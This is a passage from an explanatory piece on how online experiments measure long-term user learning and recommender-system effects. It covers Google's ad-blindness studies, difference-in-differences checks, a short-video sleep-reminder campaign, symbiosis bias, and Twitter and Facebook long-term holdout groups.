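The cookie-cookie-day comparison gives results during the treatment. A cookie is a small file that lets a website recognise a returning browser, and Google uses cookies to stand for users. One group of cookies stays on setting B throughout. Each day, Google also draws a new random group from a large pool that normally sees A, and shows it B for that day only. Google rarely draws the same cookie twice, so nearly all of the second group's past experience is with A. Both groups see B on the day of measurement:

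learning = [c(B, B) − c(B, A)] ÷ c(B, A) = (108 − 120) ÷ 120 = −10%

Suppose Google updates its ad system in the third month, and new users of B now make only 110 clicks instead of 120. Long-term users of B are still 10% less likely to click, so they make 99. The gap in the ordinary A/B test has fallen by 21 clicks, from 20 on the first day to −1, but 10 of those clicks were lost because of the update. The cookie-cookie-day comparison, 99 clicks against 110, still shows 10% learning because the update affected both groups.

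The two methods agree here because the invented users have become 10% less likely to click under either setting. They could disagree if users had learned to ignore a position on the page that B fills and A leaves empty, because a post-period under A would not detect that change.

Neither method follows people perfectly. Someone with a phone and a laptop may have a cookie in each group, and what they learn on one device will affect how they behave on the other. This makes the groups more alike, so the measured learning is too small.

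### What users learned, and what Google changed

Hohnhold and colleagues plotted the daily results for ten changes to the number of ads or the way Google ranked them. In each case, users' willingness to click moved quickly at first and then levelled off. Exponential curves fitted fairly well:

learning after t days = L × (1 − e<sup>−βt</sup>)

L is the eventual change in clicking, which differed between the ten cases, and β is the speed of learning, which the researchers assumed was the same in all ten. For example, if half of the change happened in the first 30 days, 87.5% of it would have happened by day 90. A measured drop of 10% at that point would imply an eventual drop of about 11.4%.

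These curves describe the whole group, so a 10% drop could mean that everyone clicks slightly less often or that one user in ten has stopped clicking.

The direction of the change depended on the quality of the ads users had previously seen or clicked, measured by how relevant each ad was and how good a page it led to. The researchers used this finding to build a model that predicts learning from measures available in a short experiment. They had little data, because each data point was a study that usually lasted about three months and several studies tested similar changes, so they kept the model simple enough to interpret. It does not cover changes to page layout, whose effects they found much harder to predict.

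Some people asked whether a hidden fault, such as a bias in which cookies survive for three months, might explain the results. The researchers replied that such a fault would be unlikely to vary with ad quality. They also found that stronger treatments had larger effects and that experiments which should have shown no learning showed none. This evidence answers the concern about a general fault well, but it doesn't rule out a narrower bias. If bad ads drive the most annoyed users away, those who remain in the group are more tolerant of ads, and the experiment understates ad blindness.

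The effect of ad quality suggests that users were changing their beliefs about whether ads were worth clicking. Someone who wants a cheap flight can learn to skip the ads and still want the same flight. But a habit of ignoring part of the page would also reduce clicks, and the experiments did not record why users clicked or didn't click.

Google wanted to know whether showing fewer ads would be profitable. Suppose learning in the invented example is twice as strong, at −20%. Users accustomed to B then make 96 clicks per 1,000 searches. On the day Google switches them to A, their clicks fall to 80, so a short experiment would measure a 17% loss. If they later behave like long-term users of A, their clicks rise to 100, which is 4% more than before the switch.

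Hohnhold and colleagues report strong learning effects on smartphones. Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about 50% over two years, a change that Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. In 2011 the company had already changed the formula that selects and orders ads, giving more weight to users' satisfaction after clicking. The case for these changes rests partly on judgement, because an experiment on users cannot measure how advertisers respond. The same advertisers reach both the treatment and control groups, so their reaction to a general cut in ads would not appear as a difference between the groups.

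### When the system learns too

When a service personalises what it shows, a gap in either of Google's comparisons may come from system learning as well as user learning.

Munro, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems*, show that personalisation biases the cookie-cookie-day comparison. They split the effect of a treatment into a direct effect, user learning and personalisation. In an invented example, a video app tests a new homepage for two months. Y(h, u, s) is the average minutes watched per day, where h is the homepage that people see today, u is the homepage they have been using and s is the homepage that produced the system's data on them. Each is 0 for the old homepage and 1 for the new.

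| Homepage today (h) | Homepage the user is used to (u) | Homepage behind the system's data (s) | Minutes watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 30 |
| New | Old | Old | 33 |
| New | New | Old | 35 |
| New | New | New | 40 |

The full effect of 10 minutes is the sum of three steps:

Y(1,1,1) − Y(0,0,0) = [Y(1,0,0) − Y(0,0,0)] + [Y(1,1,0) − Y(1,0,0)] + [Y(1,1,1) − Y(1,1,0)]

The direct effect is 3 minutes, user learning is 2 and personalisation is 5. A cookie-cookie-day comparison compares long-term users of the new homepage, who watch for 40 minutes, with people seeing it for the first time, who watch for 33. The difference is 7 minutes, but only 2 of those are user learning. The other 5 arise because the system has become better at choosing videos for people on the new homepage, which changes what they are shown. A post-period has the same weakness.

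The size of each part can also depend on the order of the steps. If better recommendations help only people who have learned to use the new homepage, some of the gain requires both kinds of learning, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

Measuring user learning requires the figure in the third row, for people who are used to the app's new homepage but whose recommendations come from data gathered under the old one. This combination does not occur in normal use, so Munro and colleagues propose experiments that intervene in the personalisation system.

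One of their remedies is to pair each treated user with a similar user in the control group and choose the treated user's recommendations from the control user's history. If the match is poor, the treated user gets recommendations suited to someone else and may watch less, which would look like negative learning. The app could reduce this problem by also basing the comparison group's recommendations on matched users' histories, so that imperfect matches affect both groups.

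The other remedy is to freeze personalisation as it was before the experiment. The system keeps using its old data about each person, so nothing that happens during the treatment affects what it shows them. Freezing avoids the need for a match, but the recommendations become less relevant as people's interests change. It also does little for new users, because the system has no earlier data about them.

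Both remedies can alter the learning they are meant to measure. Someone who has spent two months with recommendations based on another person's history, or on old data, may have learned less about what the new homepage offers than an ordinary user would. Changing the recommendations only on the day of measurement would avoid this, but the sudden change might itself affect how people behave.

A shared model creates another difficulty. Even if the system ignores one person's recent history, it may have learned from thousands of other treated users, which can affect the recommendations both groups receive. This matters less when the treated group is a small part of the training data.

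The basic split does not require a particular mathematical form for users' behaviour, but predicting long-term effects from an experiment of moderate length does, because the prediction depends on how learning and personalisation are assumed to continue after the last measurement. Munro and colleagues' designs recovered the correct effects in simulations, but simulations cannot show how well matching or freezing would work on a real service. Researchers attribute the lasting effect of the temporary campaign on engagement with a short-video app to system learning, which suggests that personalisation can matter in practice.

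### Microsoft's method for novelty and primacy

*Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that Microsoft applies to ordinary A/B tests to detect user learning without a special experiment. A novelty effect is an initial interest in something new that fades with time. In a primacy effect, people use a feature more as they get used to it.

Their main example is a test on the msn.com homepage, where Microsoft replaced a button for its Outlook.com email site with one that opened its Mail app. Clicks rose by 28% on the button, 27% on the neighbouring button and 4.7% on the whole page. The extra clicks on the new button then fell rapidly from day to day. The researchers believe that people clicked expecting to reach Outlook.com, clicked again when the app opened, and then tried the next button to see whether that one worked. Microsoft stopped the test early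 to avoid annoying more users. Someone who read the first day's clicks as a preference would have concluded that people liked the change.

Microsoft's method compares the gap between the groups at two times, an approach known as difference-in-differences. If T<sub>t</sub> and C<sub>t</sub> are the treated and control averages in period t, learning up to that period is

learning = (T<sub>t</sub> − C<sub>t</sub>) − (T<sub>1</sub> − C<sub>1</sub>)

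In the first search-ads example, the gap was 20 clicks on the first day and 8 after three months. The formula gives −12 clicks, the same as the cookie-cookie-day comparison. The method needs only the usual two groups, and Sadeghi and colleagues report that it can detect smaller effects than Google's approach. They also note that Google's approach requires a large pool of users and changes to the experimentation system, so teams tend to use it only when they already suspect learning.

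But difference-in-differences assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without learning. In the version of the example with the system update, it gives a change of −21 clicks, of which users' learning accounts for only −11. This problem led Hohnhold and colleagues to redesign their experiments. Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge it but think seasonal effects are rarely large enough to cause serious bias. Both views may be right for the experiments behind them. Google was looking for small changes over several months in an ad system that it kept revising, while a typical test lasts a few weeks and leaves less time for other changes.

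Sadeghi and colleagues recommend their method as a routine check. If it detects learning, the company should run the test for longer, and if the company suspects strong seasonal effects, it should consider the experimental approach. They also warn against plotting the effect by how many days each person has used the feature. Only frequent users reach a fifth day within a short test, so a trend may reflect differences between frequent and occasional users rather than learning. On a personalised service, difference-in-differences would also count the system's learning as user learning.

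### How often short experiments mislead

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, August 2026) combines published evidence with the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who met for a one-day workshop. Most participants thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and harm in the long run, or the reverse. In a Netflix analysis of 200 A/B tests, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of cases. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant effect had later become significant in the opposite direction.

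The size of an effect changes more often than its direction. Participants said that a change in ranking on social media takes around a month to have half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If that effect follows the same kind of curve as ads blindness, a two-week test would capture only about 28% of the eventual effect. The company might still make the right decision, but it would badly underestimate the effect. The table gives four cases from the review.

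| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest adds badges | Daily users up 7% | Daily users up 2.5% |
| Pandora, a music service, varies its number of ads | Measured after two months | More than double in some cases after a year |
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent falls | Time spent higher than in the control group after a year |
| YouTube lowers the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the holdout after three months |

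The Facebook and YouTube effects changed direction. Participants said this was more likely when a company changed how it judged quality or relevance, altered prices, or pushed hard for revenue in games. For example, *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, from Microsoft, points out that worse search results make people search more at first, because they have to try again, but eventually drive them away. The early rise in searches would look like greater demand for the search engine.

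Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on how often this happens. Companies usually end tests with very large effects early, and they tend to reserve long holdouts, which are costly, for their most important changes. The long experiments that exist are therefore not a representative sample. Participants also thought that published work exaggerates how common reversals are, because a reversal makes a better story.

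A long experiment may not test the same thing throughout, because engineers keep improving the feature and the algorithm keeps learning from new data. Separating the groups' training data can help isolate the effect, but the version tested may then differ from the product the company launches.

The review is about predicting business results, such as how many people will still use a service in six months, not about finding out whether users' preferences have changed. A short test may correctly predict the gap between the groups at six months without showing how much of it comes from the current feed, the users or the system's data. Users may also tire of a feature while the system gets better at choosing what to show them, so the gap can stay the same even though both have learned.

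## A sleep reminder that changed a short-video feed

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to discourage people from using the app late at night. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, generally under 30 seconds long, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. Users who got the campaign spent more time on the app at night, and were still doing so eight weeks after it ended. Luo, Yao and Zhang, who analysed the campaign in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, think it gave the recommender evidence that some people had been shown too little of what they liked.

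### The experiment

The platform has over 400 million daily users and shows a typical user about 400 videos a day. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it raised the sleep reminders' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost made a reminder more likely to appear but did not guarantee it, and ended once the user had been shown one. Each treated user therefore saw at most one boosted reminder among about 3,000 videos. The researchers followed 100,000 treated users and 100,000 control users, all active on the first day.

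At least one reminder appeared in the feeds of 18.48% of treated users and 2.26% of control users. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference between the whole groups, including the many treated users who never saw a reminder. During the campaign, time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. rose by 14.75%. Overall use rose by 2.18%, a little over two minutes a day for a typical user, who spends 1.8 hours a day on the app. Viewing of live streams, which the boost did not apply to, stayed the same.

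If the whole effect came from people who saw a reminder because of the boost, each of them must have responded much more strongly. Luo and colleagues estimate that these people's night use rose by 93% of the average. That average includes the third of users who never opened the app at night that week and so could not have received the boost. Leaving out those users lowers the figure to about 60%.

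The researchers also compared the groups' weekly totals, which give slightly different figures for the campaign week.

| Week | Night use | Overall use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 2 weeks later | +6.1% | +0.8% |
| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 6 weeks later | +4.8% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | No clear effect |

The effect on night use halved as soon as the campaign ended, then declined slowly. In the eighth week it was still much too large to put down to chance. The evidence on overall use is weaker, because each estimate for the first six weeks after the campaign is only about twice its standard error.

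The reminders may have worked as intended for some users. Among those who had not opened the app at night in the week before the campaign, night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, although the difference was only weakly significant.

### What the recommender showed afterwards

The campaign also changed the mix of videos in treated users' feeds. The table shows six of the 38 categories. The changes are relative, so a 3.9% rise in games means their share went from 3.92% to about 4.07%.

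| Category | Share of control users' feeds | Change during the campaign | Change over the next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.9% | +3.9% |
| Anime | 3.19% | +2.2% | +2.5% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +1.5% | +0.6% |
| Film and television | 9.63% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Cars | 2.33% | −1.5% | −1.8% |
| Books | 1.26% | −2.4% | −2.4% |

Over those eight weeks, treated users received about 1.2 more games videos a day than control users, but only 0.2 more celebrity videos. The small rise in celebrity videos counts against the idea that the system had discovered a liking for celebrities. Luo and colleagues reply that the categories that gained most were those already common in celebrity fans' feeds. This relationship is strong across the 38 categories.

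The individual changes are probably less certain than the published significance levels suggest. The analysis treats each day of a user's viewing as a separate observation, and its standard errors do not seem to account for the similarity between the same user's days.

### How one clip could change a feed for weeks

The researchers' explanation is that the recommender initially underestimates how much some users like celebrity videos, so it shows them few and collects little data on whether they would like more. Ordinary feedback suggests only a correction too small to change the system's policy, and the researchers call this range of small corrections an inaction zone. The boost shows these users a celebrity clip, and their response gives the system much more information than an ordinary day's viewing would. The system revises its estimate, and the new feed remains after the boost ends.

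Their model expresses this as a weighted average:

new estimate = (1 − ω) × old estimate + ω × liking indicated by the new data

The weight ω runs from 0 to 1 and is larger when the new data are more informative. The system changes the feed only if the estimate moves by more than a threshold. As an invented example, suppose celebrity videos make up 2% of a user's feed, but the user would be happiest with 10%. The threshold is 2 percentage points. In an ordinary week ω is 0.1, so the estimate rises to 2.8% and the feed stays the same. During the campaign ω is 0.5, so the estimate rises to 6% and the system changes the feed to match. The user now has a feed closer to what they like and watches more.

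Luo and colleagues could not see the platform's estimates of its users' tastes, so they looked for indirect signs of this process. If their explanation is right, the feed should change most for users whose tastes the system had estimated with the least certainty. They divided users into five groups by the share of celebrity videos in their feeds before the campaign. During the campaign, that share hardly changed for the group that had the most. It rose by 1.1% and 1.7% in the next two groups, and by 0.6% in each of the two groups that had the least. The researchers conclude that the system's estimates were least certain for the users in the middle.

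This is weak support, because none of the differences between the groups is statistically significant and the comparison covers only the campaign, when the boost was still running. The theory could also have explained a different result. If the group with the fewest celebrity videos had changed most, the researchers could have said that the recommender had neglected those users most.

### Latent or created demand

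The researchers believe that the campaign revealed latent demand, a liking that users already had but that the feed had not served. Once served, it counts as a discovered liking. The alternative is created demand, a change in taste that happened only because of what the campaign or the later feed showed people.

The evidence weakens some rival explanations. If the clips had attracted people only because they were new, interest should have centred on the reminders and then faded. One boosted clip per person is unlikely to have stayed novel for eight weeks, although novelty may explain part of the larger effect during the campaign. The clips also seem unlikely to have persuaded people that late-night entertainment was worth staying up for, since they urged people to go to sleep, and Luo and colleagues would expect any such effect to fade along with the message.

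The clips could more plausibly have persuaded users by advertising celebrity content. To test this, the researchers separated what the recommender offered from the proportion of those videos that people played. Advertising should have raised that proportion most in categories related to celebrities. After the campaign, treated users played a slightly higher proportion in almost every category, with no clear relation to how closely the category was linked to celebrities. The researchers think the recommender had instead become better at choosing videos within each category.

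That weakens the advertising explanation, but a relationship that is not statistically significant across 38 categories may still exist. Luo and colleagues also accept that the clips could have made people like the app more in general. Live-stream viewing did not change, which counts against this, though someone can come to like short videos more without wanting to watch live streams.

They dismiss habit too quickly. They argue that a habit would have led people to repeat their old viewing patterns and would not have changed the mix of videos in their feeds. But people who stayed up later during the campaign may have kept doing so out of habit, and the recommender takes the time of day into account. If people mostly watch games and anime at night, more night-time viewing would be enough to shift the daily mix towards those videos. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would show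 whether anything else had changed.

The feed may also have given users new tastes. A 30-second clip probably cannot give anyone a new taste for games, so the early rise in viewing more likely came from existing tastes or a willingness to stay up. But treated users then spent eight weeks with a different feed, and any taste they acquired from it would also have led them to watch longer and play more of what the system offered. The researchers' model cannot settle the question because it assumes that each user's tastes are fixed. Under that assumption, a lasting rise in viewing can only mean that the feed has moved closer to what the user already liked.

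They did not survey users either. Someone still watching at 4 a.m. after a reminder to go to bed may not agree that the feed now suits them better.

Another comparison group, based on Google's cookie-cookie-day method, could help settle this. Each day after the campaign, the platform would pick a different set of users from the control group and, for that day only, show each of them the feed of a treated user with a similar viewing history before the campaign. These users would see the changed feed without having been through the campaign or the weeks of altered recommendations that followed.

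Suppose that in the eighth week treated users play 24 of every 100 games videos they receive. If the newcomers also play 24, the demand was latent. If they play 21, something that has happened to the treated users since April accounts for the other 3. If that gap was absent in the first week and grew later, that would suggest the changed feed caused it rather than the reminder. If newcomers closed the gap after a few more days with the same feed, discovery would be the likelier explanation. On the day of measurement, treated users should also get a matched user's feed, so that imperfect matches affect both groups.

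### When both groups train the same model

The two groups in the sleep experiment were not fully separate, because the platform trained its recommender on data from both. If treated users' viewing raised the scores of certain games videos, control users would have received more of those too. Luo and colleagues think this had little effect, because only 10% of users were treated and the recommender relies mainly on each person's own history. They add that any influence of this kind would have made the groups more alike, so the true effect is at least as large as their estimate.

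The same leakage affects a holdout whenever a company trains one model on all users' data. The holdout's feeds then partly reflect the behaviour of people who have the feature, so users in the holdout may develop some of the same tastes.

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias, because each algorithm being tested depends on data the other helped produce. They looked for it in an experiment on a large recommender, which randomly assigned 25% of countries to an algorithm that promoted recently published content. Control countries kept the old algorithm, but those whose earlier viewing was most like that of the treated countries also watched more new content during the experiment. Treated countries showed no such pattern. The researchers caution that this is a correlation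 from a before-and-after comparison. Countries with similar tastes might have moved in the same direction anyway.

They also give a formula for the bias. In its simplest form, with half of the users in each group, it is

bias = average over users i of Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> w<sub>ij</sub>(γ<sub>0</sub> − γ<sub>1</sub>)

Here w<sub>ij</sub> is how much user j's data affect user i's recommendations, and γ<sub>0</sub> and γ<sub>1</sub> measure how useful the old and new algorithms' data are. Suppose the old algorithm recommends many unfamiliar videos and the new one recommends only safe choices. The new algorithm can then use the old one's data to find good videos without having to show anyone bad ones, so the test makes it look better than it is.

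The bias can be large enough to make the worse algorithm look better. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, analyse a "greedy" algorithm that always recommends whatever has the best average so far. On its own, it can get stuck on a mediocre video after a few unlucky results for a better one, and its losses keep growing in proportion to the number of recommendations. When it shares data with an algorithm that continues to try alternatives, its total losses stay below a fixed limit and it outperforms that algorithm. Sharing data does not reverse the result if the worse algorithm's fault is that it experiments too much. For companies that release a new algorithm in stages, Li and colleagues suggest checking whether overall results get worse as more users receive the apparent winner. If they do, the test has probably picked the wrong algorithm.

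Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe a related problem at Roblox, an online games platform. For a new version that a share ρ of users receives, they define algorithm adaptation bias as

bias(ρ) = effect measured in the test − effect of giving the new version to everyone

When ρ is small, the new version relies on training data and item popularity that mostly reflect the old one, and creators have had no reason to adapt to it. Zheng and Zhao therefore expect small tests to underestimate most improvements. They report that a new thumbnail format showed no clear benefit in tests but did show one after launch, and that changes to the ranking algorithm also did better after launch than before.

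They give no figures for either case and do not explain how they measured the effects after launch, so other changes on the platform may have contributed. The mix of users may also have shifted. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) uses a theoretical model to show that results soon after an algorithm changes can poorly predict long-run results, because the user population is still adjusting. Even so, the mechanism is plausible. If it is right, a sleep campaign aimed at every user might have changed the feed more than one aimed at 10% did.

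### Keeping the groups' data apart

The most direct remedy is to train a separate model on each group's data. This also prevents a subtler error that can arise when one of the two algorithms uses information the other lacks. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) demonstrates this error in a simulated test. For example, one algorithm might use the time of day and show thrillers only in the evening, when people like them. If the other trains on the same log without the time of day, it will overestimate how much people like thrillers in general.

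But separate models have less data to learn from, and the company has to train and store two versions of each, often for many tests at once. In Brennan and colleagues' formula, separating the data of two equal groups only halves the bias, because an algorithm that generates very useful data would have everyone's data after a full launch but has only half of it in the test.

Unequal groups make this worse. A model trained on a 5% holdout will give poorer recommendations than one trained on the other 95%, and that alone may lead people to watch less or develop different tastes. Brennan and colleagues describe a solution that compares two small groups of equal size, each with its own model, and leaves out all other users. Both models are then equally limited by a lack of data, although both groups get worse recommendations than most users do.

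Researchers can also randomise whole clusters of users who watch similar things, as the country experiment did. Each model can then train on all the data, and bias comes only from pairs of users in different clusters. By the formula, this works better than separating the data if less than half of the shared learning crosses cluster boundaries. The drawback is that a million users in 100 clusters may give an estimate only slightly more precise than one from 100 independent people.

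A company can also divide both the users and the videos, so that each group sees only its own half of the catalogue. In the simulation setting that Brennan and colleagues highlight, this reduced the bias most and clustering reduced it least. But halving the catalogue makes the service worse, and it may hurt one algorithm more than the other.

Switching all users back and forth between the two algorithms avoids having two groups at the same time. But it would be a poor way to study lasting preferences, because any taste people acquired under one algorithm would remain after the switch to the other.

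Companies can also share only part of the data. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) tested this in online advertising, where a company's model chooses an ad and bids for the space to show it. The method added a record from the old model to the new model's training data only if the new model would also have ranked that ad highly and the old model had not bid much more than the new one would. In a live test, this kept measures such as the click rate closer to those of a model free from interference than either full sharing or full separation did. The best cut-offs depended on the setting.

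On a video app, a similar filter would remove videos that the holdout's model would never have selected. Treated users' acquired tastes would still affect how they respond to the remaining videos, so some of that influence would still reach the holdout.

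## Users kept out of Twitter's ranking and Facebook's ads for years

Most company experiments last weeks or months, but Twitter kept a random group of users without a ranked timeline for years, and Facebook did the same with ads in the feed. Groups like these come closest to showing what people would be like without a feature, although they are hard to keep intact. Studies of these two groups measured what people saw and how much they valued the service, but not whether their tastes had changed.

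### Twitter's chronological timeline

Twitter, renamed X in July 2023, originally showed users tweets from the accounts they followed, newest first. In 2016 it introduced a ranked home timeline, which favours tweets that its models predict the user will like, share or reply to. Twitter kept a randomly chosen 1% of accounts worldwide on the chronological timeline. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) compared this control group with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked timeline, to find out whether ranking spread some politicians' tweets more than others'.

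Twitter reported 186 million daily users in the second quarter of 2020, which implies about 1.9 million in the control group and 7.4 million in the treatment group. It had assigned existing accounts to groups in June 2016 and new ones at sign-up. The assignment was permanent, so no account in the control group had ever had a ranked home timeline.

The control group still received other personalised features, including search results, notifications and suggestions of whom to follow. Some treated users switched to chronological order in the mobile app, though the setting reverted after a period of inactivity. Huszár and colleagues counted these users as treated, so they compared the groups as assigned.

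Twitter did not train its ranking models on the control group's data, whereas the sleep experiment used a shared model trained on data from both groups. But Twitter's engineers used the experiment's results to improve the ranking, so the treatment changed over the years.

### Which parties the ranking amplified

The researchers counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. The reach of a party's tweets is the number of people who saw at least one of them, and

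amplification = (share of treatment group reached ÷ share of control group reached) − 1

For example, if a party's tweets reached 10% of the control group and 15% of the treatment group, their amplification would be 50%. Amplification of 0% means that both groups are equally likely to see the tweets.

Huszár and colleagues applied this measure to tweets from 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries, from April to mid-August 2020. They counted only readers in the legislator's own country. The table compares the largest mainstream left and right parties, and gives percentages for the two countries where the difference was greatest.

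| Country | Left | Right | Amplified more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Liberals, 43% | Conservatives, 167% | Right |
| United Kingdom | Labour, 112% | Conservatives, 176% | Right |
| United States | Democrats | Republicans | Right |
| Japan | Constitutional Democrats | Liberal Democrats | Right |
| France | Socialists | Republicans | Right |
| Spain | Socialist Workers' Party | People's Party | Right |
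| Germany | Social Democrats | Christian Democrats and CSU | No significant difference |

Leaving out senior members of the government made little difference. Ranking did not consistently favour governing parties over the opposition, and it generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones in the same country.

When the researchers compared individual politicians rather than parties, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because politicians share readers. Suppose two politicians in a party each reach 10 of every 100 control users and 20 of every 100 treated users, an amplification of 100%. If no user sees both politicians, together they reach 20 control users and 40 treated users, so the party's amplification is also 100%. If 10 treated users see both but still no control users do, together they reach only 30 treated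 users, and the party's amplification is 50%.

The differences between American news outlets were smaller. By one rating of media bias, ranking amplified articles from left-wing sources by 12%. Under the same rating, it amplified partisan sources more than centrist ones, and the partisan right marginally more than the partisan left. A second rating gave a somewhat different order, so these results depend on how one classifies the outlets.

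### Why amplification is not preference

An amplification of 167% means that the Canadian Conservatives' tweets reached far more people on ranked timelines than on chronological ones, but it does not show that those people wanted to see them. The models promote tweets with high predicted engagement, which can include likes from a party's supporters or angry replies from its opponents.

The ratio also combines the effect of the ranking on the day with any effects of earlier ranking. By 2020 many treated users had spent four years with a ranked timeline. Some may have followed different accounts or clicked on more political tweets because of what it had shown them, and the system would have learned from those choices.

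Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) note in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in Twitter's own randomised tests, people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline. Someone who scrolls further sees more tweets of every kind, which may partly explain why every major party had positive amplification. The differences between parties are therefore more informative than any one party's level of amplification.

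Twitter could have tested whether ranking had changed people's tastes by showing both groups the same randomly chosen tweets for a few days and comparing their responses. Putting both groups on a chronological timeline would not have been enough, because after four years they might have been following different accounts.

These results describe Twitter's ranking and users in 2020. Twitter has since become X and changed its algorithm, and it is unclear whether X still keeps the chronological group.

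### Facebook users without ads

In 2013, Facebook began keeping ads out of the feeds of a random 0.5% of users. In spring 2022, researchers asked members of this group, and users who saw ads, whether they would give up Facebook for a month in return for money. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Five of the seven authors worked for Meta, Facebook's parent company, during the research.

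Facebook assigned users to the two groups by a random function of their account number and kept adding new accounts to both. According to the paper, ad-free users had never seen an ad in their feed. But the median participant had been on Facebook for more than 11 years, so at least half had joined before the experiment began in 2013. For them, the claim depends on whether Facebook was showing ads in the feed before then.

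Each participant received one randomly chosen offer, between $5 and $100, to stay off Facebook for a month, which they could accept or refuse. The researchers told participants that Facebook would later make the offer for real to some of those who accepted. This gave people a reason to answer honestly, accepting only if the money was enough for them to leave. Facebook later emailed real offers to 381 people. Of these, 170 agreed, and 113 stayed off Facebook for the month and got paid.

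A single yes or no does not reveal the exact sum a person would need, but thousands of answers to different offers show how the chance of refusal falls as the offer rises. The researchers used the model

chance of refusing = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(a + b × ln(offer))</sup>)

where a and b are numbers estimated from each group's answers. Half of the group would refuse an offer of e<sup>−a/b</sup>, which is the median value of a month on Facebook.

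The final sample had 53,083 people in 13 countries. The median value was $31.95 in the ad-free group and $31.04 in the group with ads. This difference of about 90 cents was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from the ad-free group valuing Facebook $1.25 less to valuing it $3.06 more. (The paper prints the interval with its signs reversed.)

The researchers also give a minimum detectable difference of $3.18, meaning that a study of this size would have an 80% chance of finding a significant result if the true difference were that large. A smaller difference could still exist, and the confidence interval is the better guide to its possible size. The interval's upper end, $3.06, is about a tenth of what people said a month on Facebook was worth. But it is close to the $3.18 a month that Facebook then earned from the average user worldwide, so the study does not rule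 out a cost to users about as large as that revenue.

### What the missing difference means

The result is good evidence that years of ads did not greatly change how much the typical participant valued Facebook, but it doesn't show that ads had no effect. Ads may annoy people but also help them find products they want, and these effects could cancel out. The median can also stay the same when a minority dislikes ads intensely.

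The researchers also did not measure what people wanted to buy. Someone might come to prefer an advertised brand of shoes without valuing a month of Facebook any differently, since that value probably depends more on friends and groups than on ads. A null result for how much people value Facebook therefore does not show whether the ads changed any other preference.

Only one of the two groups was also still seeing ads when they answered, so comparing their answers doesn't separate the effect of current ads from that of past ones. Facebook could have separated the two effects by showing ads to half of the ad-free group for a few weeks and removing them for some of the other users, as Google did with its search ads. If ads irritate people at first but they learn to ignore them, the half who had just started seeing ads should value Facebook less than people who have seen them for years.

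Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided participants into three groups by how long they had used Facebook and found no significant difference between users with and without ads in any group. This is some evidence against a large effect that builds up over the years, though each comparison used only a third of the sample and was less precise.

Users with ads did spend 9.4% less time on Facebook than ad-free users, although a footnote in the same paper describes the effect as going the other way. If the main figure is right, ads may have sent people to other sites or displaced posts that would have held their attention. If the company had looked only at time spent, it might have concluded that ads made Facebook noticeably less valuable to its users.

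The experiment also tests only the effect of one person losing ads while everyone else keeps them. If Facebook removed ads for everyone, it would need other income, and advertisers might change their products and prices. The experiment cannot show how people would value that version of Facebook.

### People leave, and some come back

After several years, researchers can compare only the people who have stayed. Suppose Twitter assigns 1,000 people to a chronological timeline and 1,000 to a ranked one. On the chronological timeline, 500 keen users remain, and politics makes up 20% of what they read. On the ranked timeline, 500 similar users remain, along with 100 casual users whose reading is 5% politics. The ranked group's average is 17.5%, so ranking appears to have reduced interest in politics, although nobody's interest has changed.

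Researchers can partly avoid this by following everyone they assigned, including those who left. This works for measuring time spent on the service, which is zero for someone who has left. But people who have left make no choices there, so researchers would have to contact them elsewhere to learn what they now like.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for signs that ads had driven people away. The median time since joining differed by only 11 days between the groups, and the average was slightly higher among users with ads. They also imagined adding enough long-standing users to the ad-free group to make the medians equal. Even if all of them had valued Facebook very highly, or all very little, the difference in how much the two groups valued Facebook would not have been significant.

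These checks are reassuring, but similar lengths of membership do not prove that equal numbers of users left each group. If ads had driven away new and old users in the same proportions, the median length might not have changed. Counting how many of the accounts originally assigned to each group were still active in 2022 would be a more direct check.

People who stay may also differ in whether they answer a survey. Facebook sent invitations to 9.6 million users, and 1.2 million saw one. The response rate was 3.1% in the ad-free group and 2.4% in the group with ads. The invitation appeared at the top of the feed, so some people who had learned to skip ads may have skipped it too. The researchers weighted the answers to match Facebook's users on measured characteristics, but weighting cannot correct for an unmeasured dislike of interruptions.

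New accounts create another problem, because both companies assigned accounts rather than people. Someone in Twitter's control group who opened a second account had a 99% chance of getting the ranked timeline on it. Someone who had used the ranked timeline for years could also open a new account and be assigned to the control group. In both cases, as when one person had two Google cookies, the comparison understates the effect of past exposure.

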